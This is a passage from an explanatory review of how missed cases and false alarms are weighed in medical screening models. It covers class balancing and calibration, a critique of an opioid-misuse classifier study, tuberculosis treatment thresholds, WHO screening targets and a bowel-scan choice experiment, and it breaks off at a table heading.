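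They excluded RUSBoost because its accuracy was still rising after it had used all the training data, and they had decided in advance to reject any model whose learning curve did not level off. But a rising curve is weak evidence that a model is unstable. It usually means that more data would help, as they note elsewhere in the paper. Without RUSBoost, the untuned trees are best at ratios from 1.4 to 3.0, and the tuned trees are best from 3.0 to 13.7.

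These boundaries are rough because the test set has only 226 cases, and RUSBoost missed just eight more than the tuned trees. If it had missed another four, the boundary between the two would be 3.1 instead of 4.6, and if it had missed four fewer, the boundary would be 9.3.

The upper limit matters for the settings in which Washton and Toma recommend the tuned trees most strongly. For "crisis intervention" they use a ratio of 10 and call the choice stable from 7 to 15, but at 15 the tuned trees' weighted error total is 1,857, higher than the 1,711 for flagging everyone. They also apply ratios of 5 and 10 for high-risk groups to the test counts from the general survey, although misuse would be more common in such groups. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, flagging everyone would beat the tuned trees at a ratio of 5 once prevalence passed about 27%, and at a ratio of 10 once it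 passed about 15%. A clinic serving such a group might do better to assess every patient.

### A cut-off tuned for F1

Washton and Toma tried 91 cut-offs for the tuned trees and chose 33% because it gave the highest F1 on the validation data. Like F2, F1 has an implied ratio that depends on how good the model is. For F1, the ratio is 2 ÷ F1 − 1. The tuned trees had an F1 of 0.42 on the test set, so their ratio is about 3.7, which is close to 3 only by chance.

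The 3:1 penalty in training also affects the choice of threshold. If training worked as intended, a score of 50% already corresponds to a true risk of 25%, the right threshold for a ratio of 3. A score of 33% would correspond to a true risk of 14%, the right threshold for a ratio of about 6.

The test counts suggest that the scores were somewhat too low for that. Lowering the cut-off from 50% to 33% added 117 people, of whom 29 (25%) had misused opioids. At a ratio of 3, flagging that whole group neither helps nor hurts, so the two versions have almost the same weighted error total. Within the group, people with higher scores were probably at higher risk, so the best cut-off for a ratio of 3 is likely to be somewhere between 33% and 50%. Washton and Toma would have found it in their search over 91 cut-offs if they had looked for the lowest weighted error total instead of the highest F1.

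### Balancing the classes

Equalising the two groups, as RUSBoost does, is the most common statistical default in machine learning. Other ways to do it include duplicating ill people's records and weighting each class in inverse proportion to its size. A popular method called SMOTE creates synthetic cases by picking a random point on the line between a real case and one of its nearest neighbours. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) counted 34,416 works citing the original SMOTE paper in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*. More than 5,000 of them were published in 2025, and half of the total were outside computer science.

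All these methods give a missed case the class-balancing weight, which for the opioid data is 1,711 ÷ 226, or about 7.6.

A balanced model's effective ratio can differ from its nominal one. In the table above, RUSBoost is the best choice at ratios from 2.4 to 4.6, well below its nominal 7.6. It had a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 90%, while a model that flagged everyone above the average risk would usually have much closer rates. The boosting steps, which reweight people and trees after the balancing, probably undid part of the balancing.

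The main objection to balancing is its effect on predicted probabilities. Besides the ovarian tumour study described earlier, van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated logistic regression models in 24 scenarios, varying the size of the training set, the number of predictors and the prevalence. They ran each scenario 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new people. They measured the calibration intercept, which is the amount that must be added to the predicted log-odds to make the average prediction correct. It should be zero, and a negative value means the predicted risks are too high on average.

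Without balancing, the median intercept was between −0.05 and 0.03. After balancing, it was −0.7 or lower at 30% prevalence, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −4.5 or lower at 1%. These values are close to the −0.8, −2.2 and −4.6 expected if balancing multiplied everyone's odds by (1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the prevalence. As with the tumour data, balancing did not rank people any better, and moving the cut-off worked equally well. Adjusting the intercept afterwards corrected the average prediction in almost every scenario.

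Those simulations covered only logistic regression, so it was unclear whether more flexible models would behave the same way. Carriero and colleagues (2025) simulated several machine-learning methods and found that the unbalanced models were at least as well calibrated as the balanced ones every time. Standard recalibration did not fully fix the balanced models.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models for ten clinical tasks using data from 605,842 real patients, first on the original data and then on data balanced one to one by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. Balancing lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 on average. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

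Of the ten, the study closest to the opioid data covered 4,407 people with chest pain, 11.1% of whom had obstructed coronary arteries. Logistic regression had an AUC of about 0.76 with or without balancing. Balancing moved the intercept from 0.05 to about −2.1, again roughly what the class-balancing weight predicts (a factor of 8 in the odds). A patient with a 10% risk would be told it was 47%. Balancing also raised the Brier score from 0.089 to about 0.20. Giving every patient the same 11.1% risk would have scored about 0.10, so the balanced model's probabilities were much worse than using no model, though it ranked patients as well as before.

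Rebalancing may do less harm to the calibration of tree-based models. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested two kinds of tree ensemble on five public datasets. The average calibration error was 0.052 without correction, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. Four of the five datasets had at most 3.2 negatives per positive, so the small average effect of class weights is weak evidence about rare conditions. Undersampling did worst on a dataset with 70 negatives per positive, but Liu attributed most of that error to the small training set, which had shrunk to about 50 records.

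Recalibrating the SMOTE models on held-out data reduced their error to between 0.021 and 0.025, lower than without any treatment of the class imbalance. However, the formula that corrects predictions after undersampling did not work for SMOTE, because SMOTE changes where the cases lie as well as how many there are. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, a stroke study, a logistic model tested at a second hospital had a Brier score of 0.180 with SMOTE and 0.122 without it. Recalibrating the SMOTE model on the second hospital's outcomes lowered its score to 0.123.

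Balancing may still help in some settings. Andersen and colleagues found one task, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but also made the Brier score seven times as high. Intharah and colleagues found that new variants of SMOTE beat the original in 79% of the comparisons that their inventors published, but that the gains shrank in independent studies that used strong models and tuned the cut-off. They recommend testing any new variant against class weighting and a tuned cut-off, and reporting calibration.

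Washton and Toma did not report calibration, and their decision curves could not have revealed poor calibration. In a standard decision curve, the patients flagged change with the threshold. Theirs keep the flags from one cut-off and change only the weight on false alarms, so poorly calibrated probabilities cannot make the curves worse.

### Other ratios in the same study

Washton and Toma evaluated their classifiers in several ways and found that the best model depended on the method. The tuned trees had the highest composite score, while the untuned trees had the highest expected utility. They attribute this to the low prevalence, which affects expected utility but not the composite score. A simpler explanation is that each method uses a different ratio to weight missed cases against false alarms.

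| Method | Implied R | Cheapest choice at that ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, "balanced" | 1.0 | Flag no one |
| Expected utility, "moderate asymmetry" | 1.4 | Flag no one, by a hair |
| Expected utility, "high FN aversion" | 2.2 | Untuned trees |
| Penalty in the "clinical" scenario | 3.0 | RUSBoost |
| Composite score, "specificity priority" | 3.2 | RUSBoost |
| Balanced accuracy | 7.6 | Tuned trees |
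| Composite score, "sensitivity priority" | 17.7 | Flag everyone |
| One-year healthcare costs | about 32 | Flag everyone |

In the "moderate asymmetry" utility scenario, a missed case is worth −0.50 and a false alarm −0.20, and Washton and Toma divide one by the other to get a ratio of 2.5. This is the mistake about baselines that Elkan warned of. The harm of a missed case is the difference between finding the person (1.00) and missing them (−0.50), or 1.5. The harm of a false alarm is the difference between correctly leaving someone alone (0.90) and flagging them (−0.20), or 1.1. The ratio is therefore about 1.4. The same calculation gives 2.2 for the scenario labelled 10 to 1.

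The composite score, called the Clinical Discriminative Performance Score, is a weighted average of AUC, sensitivity and specificity. The paper substitutes balanced accuracy for AUC, so half of the AUC weight goes to sensitivity and half to specificity. Under "sensitivity priority", the paper's preferred setting for screening, the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which makes the score 0.7 × sensitivity + 0.3 × specificity. With 226 cases and 1,711 non-cases, finding one more case adds 0.7 ÷ 226 to the score and one more false alarm subtracts 0.3 ÷ 1,711, so one case counts as much as 17.7 false alarms. The tuned trees had the highest score of the models, 0.623, but flagging everyone would have scored 0.700.

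The healthcare costs come from a separate analysis, in which a year of untreated misuse costs $8,000, early intervention $1,500 and a follow-up assessment $200. Finding a case therefore saves $6,300 and a false alarm costs $200. With these costs, the tuned trees are cheaper per person than the untuned ones, at about $628 against $713, but the published results have the order reversed, with $773 for the tuned trees and $755 for the untuned ones. Assessing everyone without a model would cost about $375 per person. The $8,000 is the weakest of the cost estimates, since many people who once misused a painkiller have no continuing problem and cost the health system nothing extra.

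### Swing weighting with invented experts

Washton and Toma propose setting the composite score's weights by swing weighting, in which people say how much they value an improvement in each measure across its plausible range. In the opioid example, those ranges are 30% to 80% for sensitivity, 70% to 98% for specificity, and 0.55 to 0.85 for AUC.

Each participant picks the improvement that matters most and gives it 100 points. They then score each of the others from 0 to 100 relative to it. An addiction specialist might give 100 points to sensitivity, 50 to AUC and 40 to specificity. Dividing each score by the total of 190 gives weights of 0.53, 0.26 and 0.21. The researchers average the weights across participants.

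The specialist gave 100 points to a gain of 50 percentage points in sensitivity and 40 points to a gain of 28 percentage points in specificity, so the researchers have to divide each weight by its range, or rescale each measure, before adding the weighted measures. Washton and Toma instead multiply the weights by the raw measures, which overstates the value of sensitivity relative to specificity by a factor of 1.8.

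Washton and Toma wrote five hypothetical profiles and assigned the points themselves, without any participants. The table gives the ratio each profile implies, first with the weights as they applied them and then with the ranges taken into account.

| Profile | AUC points | Sensitivity points | Specificity points | R as applied | R with ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction specialist | 50 | 100 | 40 | 14.6 | 9.5 |
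| Primary care doctor | 60 | 100 | 55 | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| Epidemiologist | 100 | 70 | 70 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Quality officer | 45 | 60 | 100 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Patient advocate | 35 | 100 | 30 | 18.7 | 11.8 |

The quality officer is supposed to care most about avoiding unnecessary follow-up, but as applied, those weights count a missed case as five false alarms, more than the three that Washton and Toma use for standard screening. This happens because equal weights on sensitivity and specificity, as in balanced accuracy, already count a missed case as 7.6 false alarms. A real quality officer who gave those answers would probably be surprised by the result.

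An exercise like this can show other researchers how to carry out the procedure and test whether the choice of model would hold across a given range of opinion. It cannot show what addiction specialists or patients think, or how much they disagree, because Washton and Toma supplied both the opinions and the spread between them. They say clearly in their methods that the profiles are hypothetical and recommend that others use real panels, but elsewhere they call the weights "empirically elicited" and discuss the limits of a five-member panel as though it were real.

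Three of the five profiles fall outside the bounds they had set for reasonable weights, although they say that all five fall within them. The epidemiologist's weight on AUC, the quality officer's on specificity and the patient advocate's on sensitivity are all too high. The bounds also decide the outcome of their main robustness test. The tuned trees ranked first under all 10,000 random sets of weights within the bounds, but every set implies a ratio of about 9 or more, and neither of the other classifiers can rank first at a ratio above 4.6. The comparison did not include flagging everyone.

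### What a real elicitation involves

Health economists have a more demanding procedure for collecting expert judgement. *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) reviews the existing guidelines, reports experiments on how people express uncertainty and sets out a protocol for bodies that decide which treatments a health service should pay for.

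Under the protocol, the organisers first choose experts, who should have substantive knowledge of the subject. They prepare the experts for the task and ask each one individually about quantities that are observable in principle. They ask for a range of plausible values as well as a best guess, to capture uncertainty. Experts can also give their reasons. The organisers then combine the answers, usually with a formula, though Bojke and colleagues accept that a group discussion may be necessary when few experts are available.

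The evidence behind many of these steps is thin. Bojke and colleagues found that the guidelines often contradicted each other and that almost none of the recommendations had empirical support. They found consistent support for reducing bias by giving experts feedback, prompting them to consider more information and avoiding unnecessary anchors, which are numbers that pull experts' answers towards them. The evidence was mixed on bias training and on whether to meet face to face or online.

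The protocol is for beliefs about facts, but a cost ratio also contains a value judgement. For opioid misuse, a panel could estimate how many of 1,000 people with a history of misuse would overdose within five years if a clinic identified them, and how many if it did not. Those estimates would be used to compute a weight, and could replace the $8,000 figure with something based on the people the model flags. They would not settle how many people should go through a needless and possibly stigmatising interview to prevent one overdose. Researchers can test an expert's factual judgement with questions whose answers they already know, but they cannot test a value judgement this way.

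Asking people directly how many false alarms they would accept to find one more case has an advantage over asking them for swing weights on sensitivity and specificity, because they do not have to account for prevalence in their heads. Either way, the choice of participants matters a great deal, and so does how disagreements are handled. Washton and Toma suggest panels of 7 to 15 people, a check on agreement using Kendall's W, and separate results for each professional group if they still disagree. Their own average corresponds to a ratio of about 10, which favours the tuned trees, but it hides the fact that two of their five profiles, as applied, favour flagging everyone.

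## Tuberculosis: doctors' stated weights against weights computed from death rates

Washton and Toma invented their panel, but Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014) put similar questions about tuberculosis to 242 practising physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh for *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*. When the physicians rated the two errors directly, their ratings made a missed case three times as bad as a false alarm. The ratios computed from published rates of death and illness were between 16 and 48.

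The decision was whether to treat a patient who was already unwell. Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, and the traditional quick test is to look for the bacteria in coughed-up sputum under a microscope. It misses many patients with the disease, and growing the bacteria in culture finds at most about 60% of cases, so the doctor often has to decide from the symptoms and an X-ray. Here a missed case is a patient with tuberculosis who goes untreated, and a false alarm is a patient without it who takes months of drugs that can damage the liver. In a population screen, a false alarm usually leads only to another test, so a ratio for treatment should not be carried over to screening.

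### Four ratios from the same doctors

On a 10-point scale, the doctors gave a median rating of 9 to leaving a patient with tuberculosis untreated and 3 to treating someone without it. They also estimated how often untreated tuberculosis and the drugs each kill people or leave them ill, and how much each kind of illness reduces a person's health. They then rated how much they would regret a death from each cause, with a natural death counting as 1. Sreeramareddy and colleagues used these answers to calculate the ratio in four ways.

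| Source of the ratio | Weight of a missed case | Weight of needless treatment | Median R | Treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ratings | 9 | 3 | 3 | 25% |
| Published rates of death and illness | 59 | 3.5 | 16 | 5.9% |
| Doctors' own estimates of those rates | 71 | 1.7 | 33 | 2.9% |
| Doctors' estimates, with regret | 252 | 5 | 48 | 2.0% |

The ratios are medians across doctors, so they do not exactly match the weights beside them.

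An earlier study in Rwanda, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023), found an even wider gap. Its 28 participants named a treatment threshold of 52.5%, which makes a missed case slightly less bad than needless treatment. Their own estimates of death and illness gave a threshold of 2.8%, which makes a missed case about 35 times as bad. Published rates gave 2.7%.

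The three methods of calculation in South Asia do not agree closely either, but all of them give a threshold under 6%. A doctor who followed any of the computed ratios would treat a patient with a 15% chance of tuberculosis, but a doctor who followed the direct ratings would not.

### The opinion inside the computed weight

The weight based on published rates looks like the objective one, and Sreeramareddy and colleagues present it as an objective standard of comparison. It has two parts. Untreated tuberculosis kills 55% of patients and leaves 19% ill, while treatment kills 0.09% and makes 5.8% ill. To add illness to death, they needed to know what fraction of a death an illness is worth, and for this they used the doctors' answers. The median answers were 0.25 for illness from tuberculosis and 0.60 for illness from the drugs, which gives

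missed case: 55 + 19 × 0.25 = 59.75

needless treatment: 0.09 + 5.8 × 0.60 = 3.57

and a ratio of 16.7, close to the 16 they report.

The ratio based on the published rates is 12 in India, 19 in Pakistan and 22 in Bangladesh. The rates are the same for all three countries, so the differences come from the fractions, which reflect doctors' opinions. Indian doctors put illness from the drugs at 0.80, while doctors in the other two countries put it at 0.50.

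The fraction for tuberculosis has little effect on the ratio because most of the harm from tuberculosis comes from deaths. Changing the fraction from 0 to 1 raises the ratio only from 15 to 21. But the 0.60 determines the result, because the drugs kill so few people that almost all the harm of needless treatment comes from illness.

| Severity of illness from the drugs (death = 1) | Harm of needless treatment | R | Treatment threshold |
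|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deaths only) | 0.09 | 664 | 0.15% |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 89 | 1.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.54 | 39 | 2.5% |
| 0.40 | 2.41 | 25 | 3.9% |
| 0.60 | 3.57 | 17 | 5.6% |
| 0.80 | 4.73 | 13 | 7.3% |

Half of the doctors answered between 0.40 and 0.80. Their median is hard to accept at face value, because it implies that a side effect of the drugs is more than twice as bad as being ill with tuberculosis. Sreeramareddy and colleagues think the doctors may have misunderstood the scenario or let regret influence their answers. If the side effect and tuberculosis were equally bad, both at 0.25, the ratio would be 39.

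The published rates are uncertain too. The 12 studies of side effects reported rates from 1.8% to 12.5%. Combined with the 0.60, these rates give ratios from 51 down to 8. The death rate for untreated disease comes from a 1978 review. Patients with a negative smear usually carry fewer bacteria and probably die less often than the patients in older studies of untreated tuberculosis. If 20% of them died instead of 55%, the ratio would be about 7.

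The calculation also counts every death from untreated disease as harm from a missed case, which assumes that treatment saves everyone. This assumption matters less, because the ratio would fall only from 16.7 to 15 if treatment prevented 90% of the harm.

### Why the stated ratio is so much lower

The scale is one reason for the gap. The largest possible ratio on a scale from 1 to 10 is 10, so a doctor who thinks a missed case is 16 times as bad as needless treatment can't express that. The interviewers allowed answers above 10, but at least a quarter of the doctors gave a missed case a score of 10 or more, and the median for needless treatment was 3. Sreeramareddy and colleagues acknowledge that such a scale tends to create a ceiling. People also rarely use rating scales to measure exact ratios. A doctor who gives 9 to one error and 3 to another may mean "very bad" and "fairly bad", not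 that the first is exactly three times as bad.

The doctors also overestimated the death rate from treatment. Their median estimate was 0.7%, about eight times the published 0.09%, and doctors in the earlier survey that this one was based on overestimated it tenfold. Overestimating the risk of killing a healthy patient would make a doctor slower to treat.

This error explains only a small part of the gap. Using 0.7% instead of 0.09% lowers the ratio based on published rates from 16.7 to 14.3. The doctors also underestimated illness from the drugs, estimating 1.5% when the published figure is 5.8%, although that figure may include milder side effects than they had in mind. Because the two errors partly cancel, the ratio based on the doctors' own estimates was higher than the published one. De Rooij and colleagues conclude from the Rwandan and South Asian studies that doctors know the rates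 fairly well, and that the gap arises when they combine those rates into a threshold.

Regret is the third explanation, and the evidence for it is mixed. The South Asian doctors rated their regret at 4 for a death from failing to treat, 3 for a death from needless treatment, and 1 for a death from justified treatment. Sreeramareddy and colleagues multiplied the weights by these scores. Their printed formula applies regret only to illness, which would make the weight of a missed case about 85, so the reported 252 makes sense only if they multiplied deaths by regret as well. Including regret increased the weights of both errors and raised the ratio between them from 33 to 48.

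Regret, measured this way, therefore widens the gap instead of explaining it. In Rwanda it seemed to have the opposite effect, since adding regret and cost raised the computed threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. De Rooij and colleagues attribute the rise to regret, though their figures also include cost. They also argue that doctors find it worse to cause harm than to allow it, because a death from needless treatment scores higher than one from justified treatment. But both of those deaths come from treating. Failing to treat scores 4 and treating needlessly scores 3, which is evidence against their argument.

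Some doctors' ratings may reflect the rules they work under. In the earlier survey, which covered Ecuador, Laos, Nepal and Rwanda, the median ratings were 10 for a missed case and 4.5 for needless treatment, a ratio of 2.2. Doctors in Laos consistently gave needless treatment a 10, which the researchers attributed to strict national guidelines that required a positive smear before treatment.

Other doctors may think a threshold of 12% means that 88 of every 100 treated patients would not have tuberculosis. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that this does not follow, because most patients have either a low or a high probability of tuberculosis and few are near the threshold. Doctors who make this mistake will probably name a threshold that is too high.

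### Which ratio deserves more weight

In the direct ratings, the median doctor in all three countries considered a missed case worse than a false alarm. The ratings are poor evidence of how much worse, because the scale ruled out most of the plausible answers. The convenience sample was also weak for this purpose. The doctors had a median age of 28 and a median of three years' experience, and Sreeramareddy and colleagues describe their experience with tuberculosis as limited.

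The main argument for the computed ratio is that anyone can check its parts and replace the ones they doubt, as in the table of severities. But it counts only death and illness in the patient. Counting the people an untreated patient can infect would raise the ratio, and counting the delay that needless treatment can cause in diagnosing the true illness, such as lung cancer, would lower it. A doctor's overall judgement may take both into account, even if imperfectly.

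A single ratio also hides the effect of how ill the patient is. De Rooij and colleagues describe a South African study that calculated treatment thresholds from doctors' choices to test, treat or do neither for a series of invented patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For hospital patients with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the threshold was 3.4% if the patient was unstable and 79.6% if the patient was stable. These thresholds correspond to ratios of about 28 and 0.26. A stable patient can usually wait for a test result, so withholding treatment for a few days does little harm. The 55% death rate in the computed weight, by contrast, assumes that the patient is never treated.

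One argument for including regret in the ratio is that doctors will not follow a threshold that feels wrong to them, but critics could object that regret mostly harms the doctor and gives a patient little reason to accept a different treatment. Sreeramareddy and colleagues recommend teaching doctors about regret, which seems safer than building it into the ratio, where a reader could no longer separate it from the harm to patients.

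For treating suspected disease that would otherwise go untreated, a ratio between about 7 and 50 is easier to defend than 3. The range is wide because side effects and the deadliness of smear-negative disease are uncertain. Better data on either would narrow it more than another survey of doctors' intuitions.

### A panel with 100 points

Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, tried to make stated weights more reliable by having people discuss them first. They adapted the nominal group technique, an established method for reaching group agreement, and tested it in classes of postgraduate students, mostly doctors.

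The participants first list every harm they can think of from acting unnecessarily and from failing to act when needed. The group rewrites these as clear statements that do not overlap and together cover all the harm. Each participant rates how important it is to avoid each harm, and the group discusses the ratings. Each participant then divides 100 points among the statements. The threshold is the share of points given to the harms of acting unnecessarily. If those harms get 25 points and the harms of failing to act get 75, the threshold is 25% and the ratio is 3. The group's threshold is the average across participants, who can divide their points again after seeing the results.

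Seven groups totaling 95 participants used the method on three decisions. In some classes, students also decided what to do for a series of invented patients, which gave a second estimate of the threshold.

| Decision | Groups | Threshold from points | Threshold from invented patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for drug-resistant rather than ordinary tuberculosis | 4 | 50% to 53% | 36% |
| Switch to second-line HIV drugs | 2 | 24% and 42% | not done |
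| Isolate a possible early COVID-19 case | 1 | 43% | 24% |

The points thresholds come from the second round of voting for groups that had one. One tuberculosis group's threshold fell from 61% in the first round to 52% in the second, after the group saw the results.

These thresholds are not comparable with the earlier ones for tuberculosis, because the choice here was between two treatments. A patient with the resistant form who gets the ordinary drugs is still a missed case, but a false alarm means giving a longer and possibly more toxic course to a patient who needed only the ordinary drugs, rather than treating someone who doesn't have tuberculosis.

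The method has an advantage over a 10-point scale because 100 points can express ratios up to 99. It also makes people consider harms that a formula omits, such as stigma or lost income. Jacobs and colleagues argue that people can weigh some of these harms only by intuition. They also think others should accept weights that experts agree on, because the experts take responsibility for such decisions every day.

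The number of statements seems to affect the threshold, though. The HIV group with the 24% threshold had listed four harms of switching unnecessarily and seven of failing to switch. The other group had listed seven and six, respectively. If every statement had received the same number of points, the thresholds would have been 36% and 54%, a gap of 18 points. The actual gap was 21 points in the first round and 17 after the second group voted again. Much of the disagreement between the groups may therefore come from how they divided the harms into statements. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that the first group's threshold was lowered because it considered fewer harms of switching unnecessarily, and that a facilitator would have raised the threshold by suggesting more.

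They also noticed that participants often judged a harm by its severity and forgot how rarely it happens. Some insisted on the importance of avoiding death even when a wrong decision would seldom lead to one. To correct this, a panel could judge only how bad each outcome is, and researchers could take its frequency from published rates. Sreeramareddy and colleagues' second ratio already separates severity from frequency in this way, but it takes severity from one person's rating of a scenario, which is a much weaker source than a discussion among informed people.

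Every group said it would accept its own threshold as policy, but this is weak support for the thresholds. The participants were students answering their teachers, and their individual thresholds varied considerably. Outside the COVID-19 group, none had been a patient with the condition. When the researchers used both, this method also always gave higher thresholds than the method with invented patients. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the principle of doing no harm may carry more weight in a group discussion. There is no correct answer to compare the two thresholds with, so it is unclear which is better.

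### Accuracy targets for screening tests

For tuberculosis screening, the World Health Organization (WHO) sets minimum levels of sensitivity and specificity for manufacturers to meet in new tests, but it does not publish a ratio for weighing missed cases against false alarms. Its 2014 target for a triage test, which is used to decide who should get a more expensive test, is commonly given as at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) replaced the 2014 profile with profiles for three kinds of test.

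| Kind of test | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity | Optimal sensitivity | Optimal specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity and specificity, used alone | 90% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| High sensitivity, used with a second screening test | 90% | 60% | 95% | 85% |
| High specificity, used alone | 60% | 98% | 70% | 98% |

The numbers come from a model with two requirements. Screening and the diagnostic tests that follow should together find at least 60% of the tuberculosis in the population, and at least 5% of the people referred for those tests should have the disease. The model assumes a prevalence of 1% for the minimum levels and 0.25% for the optimal ones. WHO then asked experts to rate the proposals, counting 80% agreement as consensus, and invited public comments.

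The second requirement largely determines the specificity. Among 1,000 people, 10 of whom have tuberculosis, a test with 90% sensitivity flags nine of the 10. For those nine to make up at least 5% of the people flagged, there can be at most 171 false alarms, which requires a specificity of about 83%. The published minimum specificity of 80% produces 198 false alarms, and 4.3% of the people flagged have the disease.

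WHO chose 5% because researchers have evaluated the diagnostic tests in groups where about that share of people have tuberculosis, so doctors should be able to interpret the results as usual. The figure allows an average of 19 false alarms for each case found among everyone flagged. People just above the cut-off have a much lower risk than the average, so the screening test may raise far more than 19 false alarms for each of the last few cases it finds. The weight of a missed case against a false alarm depends on the ratio for those last few cases, which the 5% figure doesn't measure.

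The three profiles also leave open which kind of test a clinic should use. In the same 1,000 people, a test that meets the minimum for the first kind finds three more cases than one that meets the minimum for the third, and raises 178 more false alarms. The first is better only if a missed case is at least 59 times as bad as a false alarm. WHO accepts both. It allows the third kind to find 50% of cases instead of the required 60%, because a cheap and portable test might reach people whom no other test reaches. Kohli, Korobitsyn and colleagues (2025), in *WHO target product profile for TB detection at peripheral settings*, similarly found that a less accurate diagnostic test that is easy to get can find as many cases as current practice, or more.

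A minimum can also rank two tests in an order that hardly any ratio would support. Suppose test A has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and test B has 89% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Only A meets the older target. Among 10,000 people with a prevalence of 1%, A finds one more case than B but raises 2,871 more false alarms. A clinic should prefer A only if it thinks a missed case is at least 2,871 times as bad as sending a healthy person for another test. The new profile for high-specificity tests removes the problem in this example, but the same problem can occur near any fixed limit.

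Minimum accuracy targets are still useful because a manufacturer has to design a test before knowing where clinics will use it, and a ratio alone would not tell it what to aim for. WHO describes its criteria as "indicative rather than absolute" and expects trade-offs between accuracy, price and ease of use. In community screening, for example, Scott (2025) found that software for reading X-rays missed the target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, but that using it to choose whom to test cut the cost of each case found and treated by 20% to 53%, compared with giving everyone a molecular test. This approach also found fewer cases, so the saving is worthwhile only if the programme can use the money to find more cases elsewhere or accepts missing them.

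### Thresholds for software that reads X-rays

Since 2021, WHO has conditionally recommended that computer-aided detection software may replace human readers for people aged 15 and over, and it kept this recommendation in a later guideline (WHO, 2025). EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that six products have now met WHO's performance standards. People with a positive X-ray still need a confirmatory test before treatment.

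The software gives each X-ray a score, and the user chooses the score above which to refer a person. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes how evaluators compared products by setting each one to 90% sensitivity and comparing its specificity with that of human readers. They did not propose that clinics everywhere use those cut-offs. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), WHO advises each programme to choose a sensitivity target and use local data to find the score that meets it. Programmes should check the score again after an important software update.

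This makes the threshold a local decision, but a sensitivity target still implicitly sets how many false alarms to accept for each extra case found. Suppose that near the 90% target, raising sensitivity by one percentage point lowers specificity by three. At 1% prevalence in the community, each extra case found then brings 297 more false alarms. At 15% prevalence, which is typical of patients who come to a clinic with symptoms, it brings 17. A programme that uses the 90% target in both places treats a missed case as about 17 times worse in the community than in the clinic, although the person with symptoms is probably in more danger.

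In practice, how many tests a team can run often decides the threshold. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a screening project in Manila where staff first set the software's threshold at 25, which matched the 35% of people radiologists had been referring. Two weeks later, referrals had reached 37.5%, and staff raised the threshold to 28. After eight months, they raised it to 32 following discussions with staff and others involved. Referrals fell from 32.6% to under 25%, and the share of screened people with confirmed tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%.

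If the higher threshold caused both changes, the team missed about seven more cases per 1,000 people screened to avoid roughly 70 needless referrals. That implies a ratio of no more than about 10 false alarms per missed case, lower than the 16 computed for needless treatment, even though a false alarm in Manila led only to a sputum test. The comparison is rough because the project may have screened different people in the two periods. A limited number of tests may also have forced the team to accept that ratio, whatever it thought of the harms.

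A much larger programme in Delhi's slums came close to WHO's 5% figure. According to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026), the software flagged 18,377 of 168,568 people. Of the 16,866 who completed a molecular test, 877 (5.2%) had tuberculosis, so there were about 18 negative tests for each case. The programme tested only people the software had flagged, so these counts cannot show how many cases it missed or how many more a lower threshold would have found.

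## CT colonography: a weight elicited by survey and used in a trial

The doctors in the tuberculosis studies had to say how bad each error was. It may be easier to ask people which of two imperfect tests they would rather have and work out the ratio from their choices. British researchers did this for bowel cancer screening and used the ratio in the main outcome of a study of diagnostic software.

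The test was CT colonography, a CT scan of the bowel that looks for cancers and for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. People with a positive scan go on to a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and can remove polyps. A missed case is a cancer or polyp left in the bowel, and a false alarm is a colonoscopy that finds nothing.

### Choosing between two scans

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose one option from each of a series of pairs. The options differ in a few attributes, such as accuracy, discomfort or price, which the researchers vary from one pair to the next. Someone who would pay £50 extra for a more accurate test but not £100 has shown roughly what the accuracy is worth to them, without having to name a figure.

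Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked people to choose between a "standard" scan and an "enhanced" one that differed only in accuracy. The participants were 75 patients over 55 who were coming to hospital for unrelated scans, and 50 doctors, nurses and radiographers who worked with bowel imaging. For cancer, the standard scan had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. The enhanced scan had a sensitivity of 95%, but its specificity varied between questions, from 95% down to 10%. Each person's tipping point was the largest loss of specificity they would accept. A separate set of questions covered polyps of at least 6 mm, with sensitivity rising from 80% to 90% and specificity falling from 85% to as little as 20%.

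Each question came with a picture of 5,000 marks, one per person screened, coloured by outcome. The researchers told patients that a false alarm meant an unnecessary colonoscopy, that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel, and that finding a cancer early does not always cure it. One question appeared twice to test consistency. Another, in which the enhanced scan was at least as good in every respect, identified people who had misunderstood the task. Three patients could not complete the experiment, leaving 122 people.

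| | Median loss of specificity accepted | Published R | Middle half of answers | R recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
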